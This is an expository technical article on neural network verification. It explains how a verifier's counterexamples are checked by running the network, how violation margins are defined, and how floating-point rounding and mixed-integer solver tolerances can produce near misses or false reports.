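# Checking a neural network verifier's counterexamples by running the network, and what very small output margins mean

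## What a verifier's counterexample claims

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves on a whole region of inputs, whereas ordinary testing checks only the individual inputs it runs. A verifier is a program that tries either to prove that the network satisfies a stated property everywhere in the region or to find a counterexample, which is an input where the property fails. Anyone with a copy of the network can check a counterexample by running the network on it. This usually settles whether the property fails there, but the result is harder to interpret when the output violates the property by so little that rounding error alone could explain it.

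### The query

The question people ask about a network is universal: does every input in a region $\varphi$ lead to an output in a safe set $\psi$? Solvers work on its negation, which Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First three years of the international verification of neural networks competition (VNN-COMP)*, write as

$$\exists x:\quad x \in \varphi \ \text{ and } \ f(x) \notin \psi,$$

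where $f$ is the function that the network computes. A verification query therefore consists of a network, an input region, and an output condition that describes a violation. Turning the property round is the user's job. VNN-LIB, the file format in which the annual competition VNN-COMP states its queries, cannot express "for every input", as Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, point out.

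The standard example is image robustness. A classifier computes a score $y_j$ for each class $j$ and picks the class with the highest score. For an image that the network assigns to class $c$, the input region is the box of all images whose pixels each differ from the original by at most $\epsilon$. The violation is that some other class scores at least as high as $c$.

Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, use a network small enough to work out by hand. It has two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between −2 and 2, two hidden units $a = \max(x_1+x_2,\,0)$ and $b = \max(-x_1-x_2,\,0)$, and one output $y = -a-b$. (The function $\max(z,0)$ is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU.) The property is $y > -5$, so the violation is $y \le -5$. For any input, at least one hidden unit is zero, so $y = -|x_1+x_2|$. This is never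 below −4, so no violation exists.

### Sat, unsat and unknown

The two definite answers to a query get their names from logic solvers. *Sat*, for satisfiable, means that a violating input exists, and *unsat* means that none does, so the property holds. The two are easy to mix up because *sat* sounds like the good result. The query about the toy network is unsat. If the property were $y > -3$, the query would be sat, with the input (2, 2) and its output −4 as a counterexample. A verifier may also return *unknown* or run out of time.

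A sound verifier never reports a false property as proved. A complete verifier always reaches a definite answer, given enough time. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, similarly describe a complete method as one that either proves the property or provides a counterexample. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, instead call a verifier complete if it returns "true" for every true property. By that definition, a program that searches for violations and reports "true" whenever it finds none is complete, even though failing to find a violation does not prove the property.

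### Where the input comes from

Mixed-integer solvers and SMT solvers (the letters stand for satisfiability modulo theories) treat the network as a list of constraints. The weighted sums in each layer are linear equations, so only the ReLUs cause difficulty. For a ReLU with input $z$ between known bounds $l \le 0 \le u$ and output $h$, a mixed-integer program adds a variable $\delta$ that is either 0 or 1, with the constraints

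$$h \ge 0,\qquad h \ge z,\qquad h \le u\,\delta,\qquad h \le z - l\,(1-\delta).$$

Setting $\delta = 0$ forces $h = 0$, and $\delta = 1$ forces $h = z$. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) introduced MIPVerify, a verifier that works on such a program. It searches the input region for the image where the correct class has the smallest lead, and if that lead is not positive, the image is the counterexample. An SMT-style verifier such as Marabou uses case analysis, which *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes step by step. The verifier first solves the linear constraints alone. If they have no solution, the query is unsat. If the solution also respects every ReLU, the query is sat. Otherwise the verifier picks one ReLU, splits the query into the case where it is active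 and the case where it is inactive, and starts again on each.

Both kinds of solver produce values for all the variables, including hidden units and outputs, but the counterexample consists of only the input values. The other values may differ from what the network computes. Bunel and colleagues trace Reluplex, an early SMT-style procedure, on the toy network. After its first repair step it holds the values $x_1 = x_2 = 0$, $a = 1$, $b = 4$ and $y = -5$. These values satisfy every linear equation and the output meets the violation condition, but the network's real output at (0, 0) is 0. Reluplex continues because the ReLU constraints still fail. A solver that allows constraints to be violated by a small tolerance, however, can stop with a similar but much smaller mismatch between its values and the network's.

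Bound propagation instead pushes linear upper and lower bounds through the network layer by layer, until it has a simple function that is guaranteed to lie below the correct class's lead. If this lower bound stays positive over the region, the property holds. Otherwise, branch and bound splits the region, or the two phases of a ReLU, and computes tighter bounds on each part. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and Xu, 2021) showed how to include the ReLU splits in the bounds. This method became part of α,β-CROWN, which won the competition in 2021 and again in 2026. Bounds alone never produce a counterexample, because to answer sat the verifier needs an actual input and the network's actual output for it. The point where the lower bound is lowest is a natural place to look, but the network's output there may be safe. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural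 Network Verification* (2026) calls such points "spurious counterexamples" and uses them to decide where to split next.

In α,β-CROWN, that input typically comes from a gradient attack, usually projected gradient descent. The attack starts from a point in the region, finds the direction in which the other classes gain most on class $c$, and takes a small step that way. If the step leaves the region, the attack moves back into it, then repeats the process. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), the verifier tries this attack before it computes any bounds, and again during branch and bound on the smaller subdomains, where violations may be easier to find. A failed attack does not prove that the region contains no counterexample. If the attack succeeds, the verifier has already run the network on the input it returns, at least in its own software.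 A mixed-integer solver may return an input without having done so.

### The violation margin

How badly does an input violate a property? For robustness the natural measure is the lead of the strongest rival over the class $c$:

$$m(x) = \max_{j \neq c} y_j - y_c .$$

This is the violation margin. It is positive when another class scores higher than $c$ and negative when $c$ scores highest. Jia and Rinard, like much of the robustness literature, use the same quantity with the opposite sign, so a positive value means safe.

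VNN-COMP specifications can be more complicated. They have the form of an OR of ANDs: several alternatives, each a list of inequalities that must all hold. Write every inequality as "slack $\ge 0$", where $s_{ik}$ is the slack of the $k$-th inequality in the $i$-th alternative. Then

$$m(x) = \max_i \, \min_k \, s_{ik}(f(x)).$$

An alternative holds only if all its inequalities hold, so its value is the minimum over them. Only one alternative needs to hold, so the overall value is the maximum over the alternatives. Bunel and colleagues use this translation of AND and OR to turn any such property into a single number.

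Brix and colleagues cite a requirement for ACAS Xu, a family of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. When an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, neither "strong left" nor "strong right" may have the lowest of the five scores. An input violates the requirement if either has the lowest score. Suppose the scores are 0.1 for strong left, 0.4 for strong right, 0.3 for clear of conflict, 0.5 for weak left and 0.2 for weak right. Strong left is below the last three by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1, so its smallest slack is 0.1. Strong right's smallest slack against the same three scores is −0.2. The margin is the larger of the two slacks, 0.1, and the input is a violation.

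Because $m$ measures only outputs, a separate test must check whether $x$ lies in the input region. If a specification pairs different input boxes with different output conditions, only the alternatives whose box contains $x$ count. The value of $m$ also depends on how the inequalities are scaled. Multiplying an inequality by 1000 multiplies its slack by 1000 without changing the network or the meaning of the property.

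Whether a tie, $m = 0$, counts as a violation depends on whether the specification uses strict or non-strict inequalities. For the toy network with the violation $y \le -4$, the input (2, 2) has margin exactly zero and is a counterexample. If the violation is $y < -4$, the same input is not a counterexample and the query is unsat. The convention varies between papers, and sometimes within a few lines of the same paper. In Brix and colleagues' robustness example, the correct class must have strictly the highest score, so a tie is a violation; in their ACAS Xu example, a tie with one of the other scores is not. Szász and colleagues count ties as safe, while Jia and Rinard assume that no two scores are equal. VNN-LIB has both kinds of comparison. The test for a violation is $m \ge 0$ with non-strict inequalities and $m > 0$ with strict ones. If a specification mixes them, a checker has to go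 back to the individual inequalities when $m$ is zero.

A candidate is an input that a solver reports and nobody has yet checked. A *near miss* is a candidate inside the input region whose margin is negative but within a small stated tolerance of zero when someone runs the network. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the competition set this tolerance at $10^{-4}$ and put near misses in a separate class.

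### Floating-point numbers and "full precision"

Near misses and ties matter because computers calculate with floating-point numbers rather than real numbers. A floating-point number is a significand times a power of two, with a fixed number of bits for the significand and the exponent. The 32-bit format has 23 bits for the significand, 8 for the exponent and 1 for the sign; the 64-bit format has 52, 11 and 1. When the exact result of an operation does not fit the format, the computer rounds it, normally to the nearest number that does.

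Between 1 and 2, neighbouring 32-bit numbers lie $2^{-23}$ apart, so rounding to the nearest moves a result by at most half of that. The spacing doubles with each power of two, which keeps the relative error roughly constant. For one addition or multiplication, leaving aside results too large or too tiny for the format,

$$\text{computed result} = \text{exact result} \times (1+\delta), \qquad |\delta| \le u .$$

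The constant $u$ is the *unit roundoff*: $2^{-24}$, about $6.0 \times 10^{-8}$, for 32-bit numbers, and $2^{-53}$, about $1.1 \times 10^{-16}$, for 64-bit numbers. Szász and colleagues give a minimal example of the difference. The sum $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ comes out as 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, because $2^{24}+1$ needs one bit too many, and as 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. (The order of the terms matters too.)

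Between 8 and 16, 32-bit floating-point numbers are spaced $2^{-20}$ apart, or about $10^{-6}$. If two classes both score in that range, the computed margin between them is either exactly zero or at least about $10^{-6}$ in size. Exact ties are therefore more likely in a running network than in exact arithmetic.

The phrase "full precision" has two meanings. Szász and colleagues use it for the network as an idealized function on real numbers, with no rounding. Engineers who compress networks use it for the network run in ordinary 32-bit floats, which also involves rounding, as opposed to 16-bit or 8-bit versions. "Real-arithmetic network" is a clearer name for the first.

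Many verifiers treat the network as a function on real numbers, so their counterexamples are claims about a function that no deployed system computes exactly. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) makes this explicit in the new version of the query format. A query whose variables are declared as 32-bit floats is about the network in floating point. Declaring them as "real" lets the solver use real arithmetic, and the format acknowledges that the answer may then be wrong for the network as executed.

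### One run for sat, no single run for unsat

A checker can test a sat answer by running the network on the candidate input, then checking that the input lies in the region and that the output meets the violation condition. Isac and colleagues describe the satisfying assignment as an efficient proof for this reason. The check doesn't depend on how the solver found the input, and a bug in the solver cannot make a harmless input into a violating one.

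A single run cannot confirm an unsat answer, because unsat is a claim about every input in the region. Running every input is impractical. For a 28 by 28 greyscale image, two permitted values per pixel already give $2^{784}$ inputs, around $10^{236}$. A proof can support an unsat answer. For the toy network, the proof has two cases. If $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$, then $b = 0$, $a$ is at most 4, and $y \ge -4$. If $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$, the same holds with $a$ and $b$ exchanged. Either way, $y > -5$. Proof-producing verifiers write out a tree of such cases, and a separate program checks it. Each leaf has a set of multipliers that combines the linear constraints into an obvious contradiction. Every ReLU that the bounds leave undecided can double the number of cases, so the tree may grow exponentially.

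Complexity theory suggests that the imbalance will last. Verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every sat answer has a short witness that can be checked quickly. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) observes that a way to produce similarly short proofs for every unsat answer would establish that NP = coNP, which is an open problem but which most complexity theorists expect to be false. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) shows that verification against linear specifications stays in NP for quantised networks, so sat answers still have short witnesses under finite-width arithmetic.

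Only a handful of verifiers produce unsat proofs, mostly in their own formats, according to *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025). *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists a requirement for such proofs as a longer-term goal.

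## How a reported counterexample is checked by running the network

Replaying a candidate means running the network on it and testing the result. To do this, a user needs the candidate, the network file, the specification and a reference execution, which is the particular software, number format and hardware that run the network. In VNN-COMP, the network is stored in ONNX, a standard file format for trained networks, and the reference execution uses ONNX Runtime, a program that runs ONNX files, on a CPU.

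### The procedure

```
replay(candidate_file, model_file, spec, tol):
    v = input values in candidate_file      # skip any outputs listed there
    x = v converted to the model's input type and shape
    A = alternatives in spec whose input constraints x satisfies exactly
    if A is empty:           return REJECTED (outside the region)
    y = output of model_file on x, in the reference execution
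    if y contains a NaN:     return REJECTED (no usable output)
    m = max over A of (min over its output inequalities of the slack at y)
    if m >= 0:               return VIOLATION
    if m >= -tol:            return NEAR MISS
    return REJECTED (output does not violate)
```

`tol` is the tolerance for near misses, and NaN ("not a number") is the floating-point result of operations such as zero divided by zero. With strict inequalities, the test for a violation becomes `m > 0`, and the next line handles a tie. The reason for a rejection is worth recording, because an input outside the region indicates a different fault from an input whose output is harmless.

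### Why the steps come in this order

Candidate files usually list output values next to the inputs, but the replay does not use them because they are part of the claim being checked. If Reluplex had reported its intermediate values for the toy network, a checker that relied on the output of −5 would have accepted a violation that does not exist.

According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, some tools left the outputs out of their counterexample files, others gave values that differed from ONNX Runtime's, and the rules were ambiguous about how to handle these cases. The organizers decided to discard all reported outputs and judge only the inputs. The reported values are still useful for debugging, since a large gap between them and the recomputed ones suggests that the solver was working on a different function from the one in the network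 file.

The checker next converts the input, before testing the constraints, because conversion can change it. If the checker tested the constraints first, it could approve one input and run the network on another. The candidate file is text, while the network takes binary numbers of a fixed type, usually 32-bit floats, in an array of a fixed shape. Recovering a 32-bit float exactly from text can require nine significant decimal digits, and a 64-bit float can require seventeen. A tool that prints six digits may therefore report a different input from the one it found. A solver that calculates in 64-bit arithmetic can also report a value that no 32-bit float equals, which conversion then rounds to a neighbouring 32-bit float.

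Mistakes in writing the file also count against the tool. Ladner and colleagues report that Agate, a new verifier in the 2026 competition, submitted invalid witnesses because of a last-minute bug in the code that post-processes its counterexamples. Agate's search may well have found real violations in some of those cases, but the replay checks only what is in the file.

The constraint test comes before the run, partly because it takes little compute and partly because an output is not evidence if the input lies outside the region. The test also determines which alternatives count towards the margin. It allows no tolerance, since a tolerance would enlarge the region and so change the query. It also matters whether the inequalities are strict. The README for DNNV, a framework that runs several verifiers on properties written in one common language, is reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *dnnv* and contains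 a sample robustness property with strict inequalities on both sides of the box. A point exactly on a face of that box is therefore outside the region, and a projected gradient attack often ends on a face.

Then the checker runs the original model file. Verifiers usually search on a translated version of it. Marabou, for example, merges variables it finds to be equal and removes constant ones, so it has to map its solution back to the original numbering. Agate combines the network and the specification into one new model. A translation can contain a mistake, and a replay on the translated network would repeat it. Running the original file in separate software tests the translation as well as the search.

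A replay doesn't depend on the verifier's code, which matters for a tool such as Vibecheck, which came second in 2026. Its team created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool, and describes it as "vibe-coded". A replay tests its sat answers the same way it tests those of a tool written by hand over years.

The checker computes the margin last. If the violation condition only compares two outputs, the checker can compare them directly without further rounding. Some specifications use weighted sums of outputs, and it makes sense to calculate these in 64-bit arithmetic to minimize the error the checker adds.

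### An example with one ReLU

Take the network

$$y = \max(x, 0) - b,$$

where $b$ is the 32-bit float nearest to 0.1. The specification gives the region $0 \le x \le 0.1$ and the violation $y \ge 0$, so the margin $m(x)$ is just $y$.

No 32-bit float equals 0.1. In this range neighbouring floats are $2^{-27}$ apart, about $7.45 \times 10^{-9}$, and the two on either side of 0.1 are

$$13421772 \times 2^{-27} \approx 0.09999999404, \qquad 13421773 \times 2^{-27} \approx 0.10000000149 .$$

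The upper one is closer, so it is the value of $b$. It is also what a checker gets when it converts the text "0.1" to a 32-bit input.

Suppose a solver reports the candidate $x = 0.1$. The conversion turns it into $b$, and the network outputs $b - b = 0$, which meets the violation condition. But $b$ is about $1.5 \times 10^{-9}$ larger than 0.1, so if 0.1 means the exact decimal number, the network's actual input is outside the region. The next float below $b$ is in the region, but its output is $-2^{-27}$, about $-7.45 \times 10^{-9}$, which makes it a near miss.

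If the checker also rounds the bound to a 32-bit float, the bound becomes $b$, and the input $b$ is then allowed.

| Input to the network | Bound read as the decimal 0.1 | Bound read as a 32-bit float |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10000000149 | outside the region, rejected | inside, $y = 0$, violation |
| 0.09999999404 | inside, $y \approx -7.45 \times 10^{-9}$, near miss | inside, $y \approx -7.45 \times 10^{-9}$, near miss |

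The network's two subtractions are exact in 32-bit floats, so all the rounding happens when software converts the text "0.1" to a binary number. It does this once for the constant in the network, once for the candidate, and perhaps once more for the bound.

With the decimal bound the query is unsat. The output never falls as $x$ grows, so in real arithmetic its largest value over the region is $0.1 - b$, about $-1.5 \times 10^{-9}$, and over 32-bit inputs it is $-7.45 \times 10^{-9}$. With the 32-bit bound the query is sat, and $b$ is its only counterexample. So one verifier could prove the property, another could return a counterexample, and each would be right about its own reading of the same line of text. (Reading the bound as a 64-bit float gives the same verdicts as the decimal here, because the 64-bit version of 0.1 is too large by only about $5.6 \times 10^{-18}$.)

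In the same example, doing the steps in the wrong order can produce a false report. Suppose a checker reads the bound as a decimal and tests the text "0.1" against it before converting the text. The test passes because 0.1 does not exceed 0.1. The checker then runs the network on $b$, gets an output of zero and reports a violation, even though the property holds.

Programmers can choose a reading without noticing. When NumPy, the standard Python library for arrays, compares an array of 32-bit floats with the ordinary Python number 0.1, it first rounds the 0.1 to 32 bits, so the test `x <= 0.1` accepts $b$. The 2026 competition rule, as Ladner and colleagues word it, requires the input to satisfy the original input specification without tolerance, which fits both readings. The safest remedy is to make the specification exact. An author who means the 32-bit bound can write out its full decimal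 expansion, 0.100000001490116119384765625, or pick a bound such as 0.125 that binary floats represent exactly. Constants in the output condition need the same care, although the constant in this example is zero, which causes no trouble.

With a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, every input from about 0.0999 up to the bound is labelled a near miss. That range contains roughly 13,400 32-bit floats, and under the decimal reading none of them violates the property. The label is therefore a reason to look more closely at the candidate, but it cannot be counted as a violation. A tolerance on the input would do more harm, because an allowance of only $2 \times 10^{-9}$ would admit $b$ and turn an unsat query into a sat one.

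### What verifiers check before they answer sat

The documentation discussed below does not establish whether Marabou, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, nnenum or DNNV performs a final replay itself, or which runtime, number format and tolerance it would use. Finding out would require reading each tool's source code.

*Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (2024) notes that verifiers often try adversarial attacks before the verification step, which takes more computation. An attack runs the input through the network, so a counterexample it finds is less uncertain than one from a constraint solver.

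According to *Verification of DNNs with Marabou* (Isac, 2026), the constraint solver Marabou returns sat once the linear solver's values satisfy the activation constraints. This checks the solver's own variables without running the ONNX file.

Marabou's Python interface has functions for replaying a counterexample. `solve` returns the satisfying values, `evaluateWithoutMarabou` runs the ONNX model on a given input, and `findError` returns, for each output, the difference between the solver's evaluation and a separate one. The user calls these functions, and the interface documentation doesn't mention any automatic call before Marabou answers `sat`.

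The script in Marabou's *ONNX Example* makes such a comparison once. It evaluates a small convolutional network at an input of all ones, with Marabou and with ONNX Runtime, and requires the largest difference to be below $10^{-6}$. This threshold checks agreement at one arbitrary point and is not a tolerance for accepting counterexamples. Earlier, the script runs a robustness query that should be sat, in which 128 pixels may each vary by 0.03 around 0.5 and the first output must reach 6. It counts the query as sat if Marabou returns a non-empty set of values, and it does not run the network on them. Isac calls the documentation of the Python interface outdated, so the current program may do more than this.

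α,β-CROWN runs on CPUs and GPUs in 32-bit or 64-bit floating point, and its bound computations use the PyTorch library, according to the team's description in Ladner and colleagues. For smaller networks the tool can also use mixed-integer programming. The description does not mention whether it runs the network on an input found that way, and it gives no tolerance for a check before the answer sat.

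NeuralSAT searches over activation patterns, which record whether each ReLU is active or inactive. According to Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, in *NeuralSAT*, the tool returns sat once it finds a complete pattern that satisfies the query, and the user can then ask for a counterexample input. Because the pattern records only ReLU states, the tool must compute an input before anyone can replay the counterexample. NeuralSAT also uses sampling and gradient attacks to find counterexamples quickly, and it writes its counterexamples in the competition's text format. Where they describe the search and the tool's features, Duong and colleagues don't mention replaying counterexamples or specify a number format or tolerance for doing so.

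For the other two tools, the only sources are short READMEs. Bak's *nnenum* README describes a verifier that loads ONNX files directly and can add attacks from the foolbox library to its search. According to DNNV's README, the option `--save-violation` writes a counterexample to disk as a NumPy array. This format suits later replay because a binary array keeps every bit of the input and avoids conversion to decimal text. Neither README mentions a validation step or a tolerance.

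A user who has to rely on a counterexample should replay it, even if the tool that reported it has already run the network. A run in PyTorch on a GPU can give slightly different outputs from a run of the ONNX file on a CPU, and when the margin is tiny, that difference can change whether the counterexample holds.

### Counterexamples that are not errors

A candidate can pass every step of the replay and still reveal nothing wrong with the network. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) studied how often this happens with image classifiers in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*. In one of their examples, α,β-CROWN returns a slightly altered image of a handwritten 0 that the network labels 6. The image violates the property as written, but it does look like a 6, and a person might well give the same answer as the network.

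Afzal and colleagues introduce an oracle $O$, which stands in for a domain expert and assigns each image a set of acceptable labels. A counterexample $x'$ is a *false positive* if the network's label for $x'$ is in $O(x')$, and a *true positive* otherwise. Unlike a spurious counterexample, a false positive does violate the property when the network is run on it, but the property is too strict.

Afzal and colleagues used other classifiers as the oracle because there were thousands of images, too many to inspect by hand. They used nine classifiers for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and thirteen for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. A label counted as acceptable if at least three of the nine, or four of the thirteen, predicted it. They then ran α,β-CROWN on three competition networks per collection, with about 1,000 images for each combination of network and $\epsilon$.

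The paper reports that 6.9% of the counterexamples for MNIST and 1.95% of those for CIFAR-10 were false positives, but these figures match only the first network and setting for each dataset (48 of 695 and 12 of 615). The counts for all the networks together give 5.7% for MNIST (190 of 3,320) and 3.4% for CIFAR-10 (75 of 2,231).

Even these false-positive rates may be too low. Afzal and colleagues checked the counterexamples for the first network of each collection by hand. For MNIST, they found that 13 of the 48 counterexamples the classifiers had marked as false positives were real errors, and that 44 of the 647 marked as real errors were false positives. That makes 79 false positives out of 695 (11.4%), of which the classifiers had caught only 35. (The paper gives 12.86%, which does not fit its own counts.) For CIFAR-10, the corrected rate is 5.7%. These numbers depend on human judgement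 about ambiguous images, so other judges could arrive at somewhat different ones.

No improvement to the replay would filter out these cases, because the replay tests the written property and the fault lies in the property. Afzal and colleagues change the property instead. Let $E$ be the set of labels that the classifiers accept for the original image. The network may now answer with any label in $E$, and a violation requires some label outside $E$ to score at least as high as every label inside it. In terms of the violation margin,

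$$m(x') = \max_{i \notin E} \; \min_{j \in E} \; (y_i - y_j).$$

This is again an OR of ANDs, so ordinary verifiers and replay can handle it. One image could pass for a 1 or a 7. For the original query, the verifier found a counterexample that the network labelled 1. When both labels were allowed, it found another that the network labelled 8, which is a much clearer error.

On the hand-inspected MNIST network, the new property reduced the false positives to 22 out of 682, or 3.2%. Some probably remain because $E$ describes the original image, while the altered image can resemble a digit that the original did not. The verifier also proved the new property for 307 images, compared with 294 for the old one.

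## Why solvers report violations that the network does not show

When a candidate counterexample fails the replay, the error may be in the search method, in the solver's arithmetic, or in the code that turns the network into constraints and the solver's answer back into an input. The solver's full answer often shows where the error occurred, because it contains a value for every hidden unit as well as for the inputs.

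Suppose a hidden unit has weights $w$ and bias $b$ in the original network file. In the solver's answer, let $p$ be the list of outputs from the previous layer, $z$ the unit's input and $a$ its output. Two differences are worth computing:

$$\text{linear gap} = z - (w \cdot p + b), \qquad \text{ReLU gap} = a - \max(z, 0).$$

The linear gap and the ReLU gap are both zero in an exact solution. A nonzero linear gap means the weighted sum is wrong, and a nonzero ReLU gap means the activation is wrong. Because each gap uses the solver's own values for the previous layer, an error in one layer does not produce gaps in later layers.

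### Relaxed constraints

A relaxation is a looser model of the network that is easier to solve. In the usual relaxation, a ReLU whose input lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$ only has to satisfy

$$a \ge 0, \qquad a \ge z, \qquad a \le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

On a graph of $a$ against $z$, these inequalities describe a triangle whose two lower sides are the ReLU. All values the network can produce satisfy them, so if the relaxed query has no solution, the original query has none either. But the relaxed query may have a solution when the original has none, because the inequalities also allow values the network cannot produce.

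In the toy network with $y = -a-b$, the first ReLU receives $z = x_1 + x_2$ and the second receives $-z$, both between −4 and 4. The relaxation gives $a \le (z+4)/2$ and $b \le (4-z)/2$, so $a + b \le 4$ and $y \ge -4$. This proves $y > -5$. For the property $y > -3$, where the violation is $y \le -3$, the relaxed model allows the input (0, 0) with $a = b = 2$ and $y = -4$. The network outputs 0 at (0, 0), so this candidate fails the replay by a wide margin, and both its ReLU gaps are 2. The query is still sat, because the network's output at (2, 2) is −4.

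Splitting on the first ReLU fixes the problem. In the case $z \ge 0$, $a$ must equal $z$ and $b$ must be 0, so $y = -z$. A violation now requires $z \ge 3$, and every input the solver finds in this case, such as (2, 2), is a real counterexample.

Sometimes the solver can repair the values without splitting. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows this on a network whose output equals its input for inputs between 0 and 1. The query requires an output of at least 0.5. Reluplex starts with every value at zero and raises the output to 0.5. It also raises the output of one ReLU to 0.5 to keep the linear equations true, but that ReLU's input is still 0. At this stage the candidate would be the input 0 with a supposed output of 0.5. Reluplex then raises the ReLU's input to 0.5, which breaks the equation linking it to the network's input, so it raises the network's input to 0.5 as well.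 After one more adjustment to the other hidden unit, every constraint holds and the input 0.5 is a real solution.

Reluplex splits on a ReLU only after repairing it five times, a threshold Katz and colleagues chose by experiment. They found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often tightened the bounds enough to settle all the others.

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, now uses a different procedure by default, called DeepSoI (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024, *Marabou 2.0*). It adds up the amounts by which the current values violate the activation constraints and searches within the relaxation for values that bring this total to zero. With the ReLU gap, the natural measure of violation for a ReLU, the relaxed solution at (0, 0) in the toy network has a total of 4, and the real one at (2, 2) has a total of 0. If the search gets stuck, Marabou splits on the constraint with the largest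 estimated effect on the total. In floating-point arithmetic, however, a test for zero normally has to accept anything below some small threshold, so this procedure can also leave a small mismatch.

A complete solver for ReLU networks should therefore never report sat while a ReLU gap is large. If one does, it probably has a bug that treats a relaxed solution as final. Smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid are different, because no finite number of splits turns a curve into straight lines. Marabou has an optional mode that passes the whole query to Gurobi, a commercial solver for mixed-integer programs. This mode can encode a ReLU exactly but can only relax a sigmoid, so the values Gurobi finds for a sigmoid network may differ from anything the network computes. Marabou also has a refinement mode for sigmoid and tanh that narrows this gap by adding further linear constraints, but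 the user still needs a replay to find out whether the remaining gap matters.

### Solver tolerances

Mixed-integer solvers produce small mismatches with the network even when the encoding is exact, because they accept values that nearly satisfy the constraints. The encoding uses a variable $d$ to switch each ReLU on or off through two upper limits on its output, $a \le u\,d$ and $a \le z - l\,(1-d)$.

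A floating-point solver cannot require $d$ to be exactly 0 or 1, so it accepts any value within a set tolerance of an integer. Gurobi's default tolerance has long been $10^{-5}$ for integrality and $10^{-6}$ for ordinary linear constraints. A verifier can change both defaults, so the values for a particular run are in its settings.

Take a ReLU with bounds $l = -1000$ and $u = 1000$ and an input of $z = -1$. The true output is 0. If the solver accepts $d = 0.00001$ as zero, the two upper limits become

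$$a \le 1000 \times 0.00001 = 0.01, \qquad a \le -1 + 1000 \times 0.99999 = 998.99,$$

so the solver may set $a$ to 0.01. If the next layer multiplies this output by 5, the result moves by 0.05.

That is enough to produce a false report. Consider the network

$$y = 5\max(x, 0) - 0.04$$

on the region $-2 \le x \le -1$, where the violation is $y \ge 0$. The ReLU is off throughout the region, so the output is always −0.04 and the query is unsat. A solver that uses the loose bounds of ±1000 can nevertheless choose $x = -1$, $d = 0.00001$ and $a = 0.01$. It then calculates $y = 0.05 - 0.04 = 0.01$ and answers sat. On replay the margin is −0.04, which is 400 times too large to count as a near miss under the 2026 competition rules. So although the solver's tolerance is tiny, the candidate fails by an amount that looks like a serious bug.

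Larger bounds allow larger errors because they multiply the tolerance. With bounds of −1 and 1 and an input of −0.5, the same $d$ allows $a$ to be at most 0.00001, and the result moves by 0.00005, a thousandth of the earlier error. When the ReLU is on, the error depends on the lower bound $l$. If the solver accepts $d = 0.99999$ as one, $a$ may exceed $z$ by up to $0.00001 \times |l|$.

In both cases the tolerance on $d$ can only make the ReLU's output too high, since the lower limits, $a \ge 0$ and $a \ge z$, do not involve $d$. The errors need not cancel across units, however, because the solver is looking for a violation and can use the slack wherever it helps. For a network with one hidden layer, outgoing weights $v_i$ and tolerance $\tau$, the error in the output can reach

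$$\tau \sum_i |v_i| \max(u_i, -l_i).$$

A hundred units like the one above could together move the output by 5.

If $d$ could take any value between 0 and 1, the encoding would reduce to the triangle relaxation. The two upper limits on $a$ are equal when $d = (z-l)/(u-l)$, and substituting this value into $a \le u\,d$ gives the relaxation's upper bound. The tolerance therefore admits a small part of the relaxation, and wider bounds make that part larger.

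These errors are easy to recognise if the solver's values are available. Some $d$ is close to an integer but not equal to it, and the same unit has a positive ReLU gap no larger than the tolerance times a bound. Rerunning the solver with a lower tolerance shrinks the gap.

The tolerance on linear constraints usually also applies to the bounds on the input. A solver may return a pixel that is $10^{-6}$ above its limit, and the replay will reject the candidate as outside the region. The simplest fix is to move each such value back to the limit before the replay. This changes the margin slightly, so only a replay of the corrected input can confirm the violation.

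**Tighter bounds** reduce the problem at its source. In the example, the region alone implies that the ReLU's input never exceeds −1, so the solver can set $a = 0$ and drop $d$. When α,β-CROWN uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks, it first computes tight bounds for the intermediate layers, according to its team's description in Ladner and colleagues. Marabou offers seven methods of computing bounds, and the four most demanding call an external solver. Tighter bounds take time to compute, but they usually shorten the search as well.

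**Fixing $d$ and solving again** takes little compute. The verifier rounds every $d$ to 0 or 1, which fixes each ReLU as on or off and leaves an ordinary linear program. In the example, rounding $d$ to 0 forces $a = 0$ and $y = -0.04$, so the linear program has no solution. This rules out only one combination of on and off, and the solver must still search the others before it can return unsat. If the linear program does have a solution, its ReLU gaps come only from the much smaller tolerance on linear constraints.

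**Exact rational arithmetic** removes both tolerances and rounding, but it is slow. Katz and colleagues put the slowdown at an order of magnitude or more, because each step multiplies and divides fractions whose numerators and denominators can grow large. They also tested several solvers on eight simple, satisfiable queries about two ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours per query. Among the SMT solvers, which use exact arithmetic, CVC4 and Z3 solved none, and Yices and MathSAT solved two each. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on any one. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of exact arithmetic, since the SMT solvers also had no built-in support for ReLUs, and Gurobi ran out of time on five queries even though it uses floating point.

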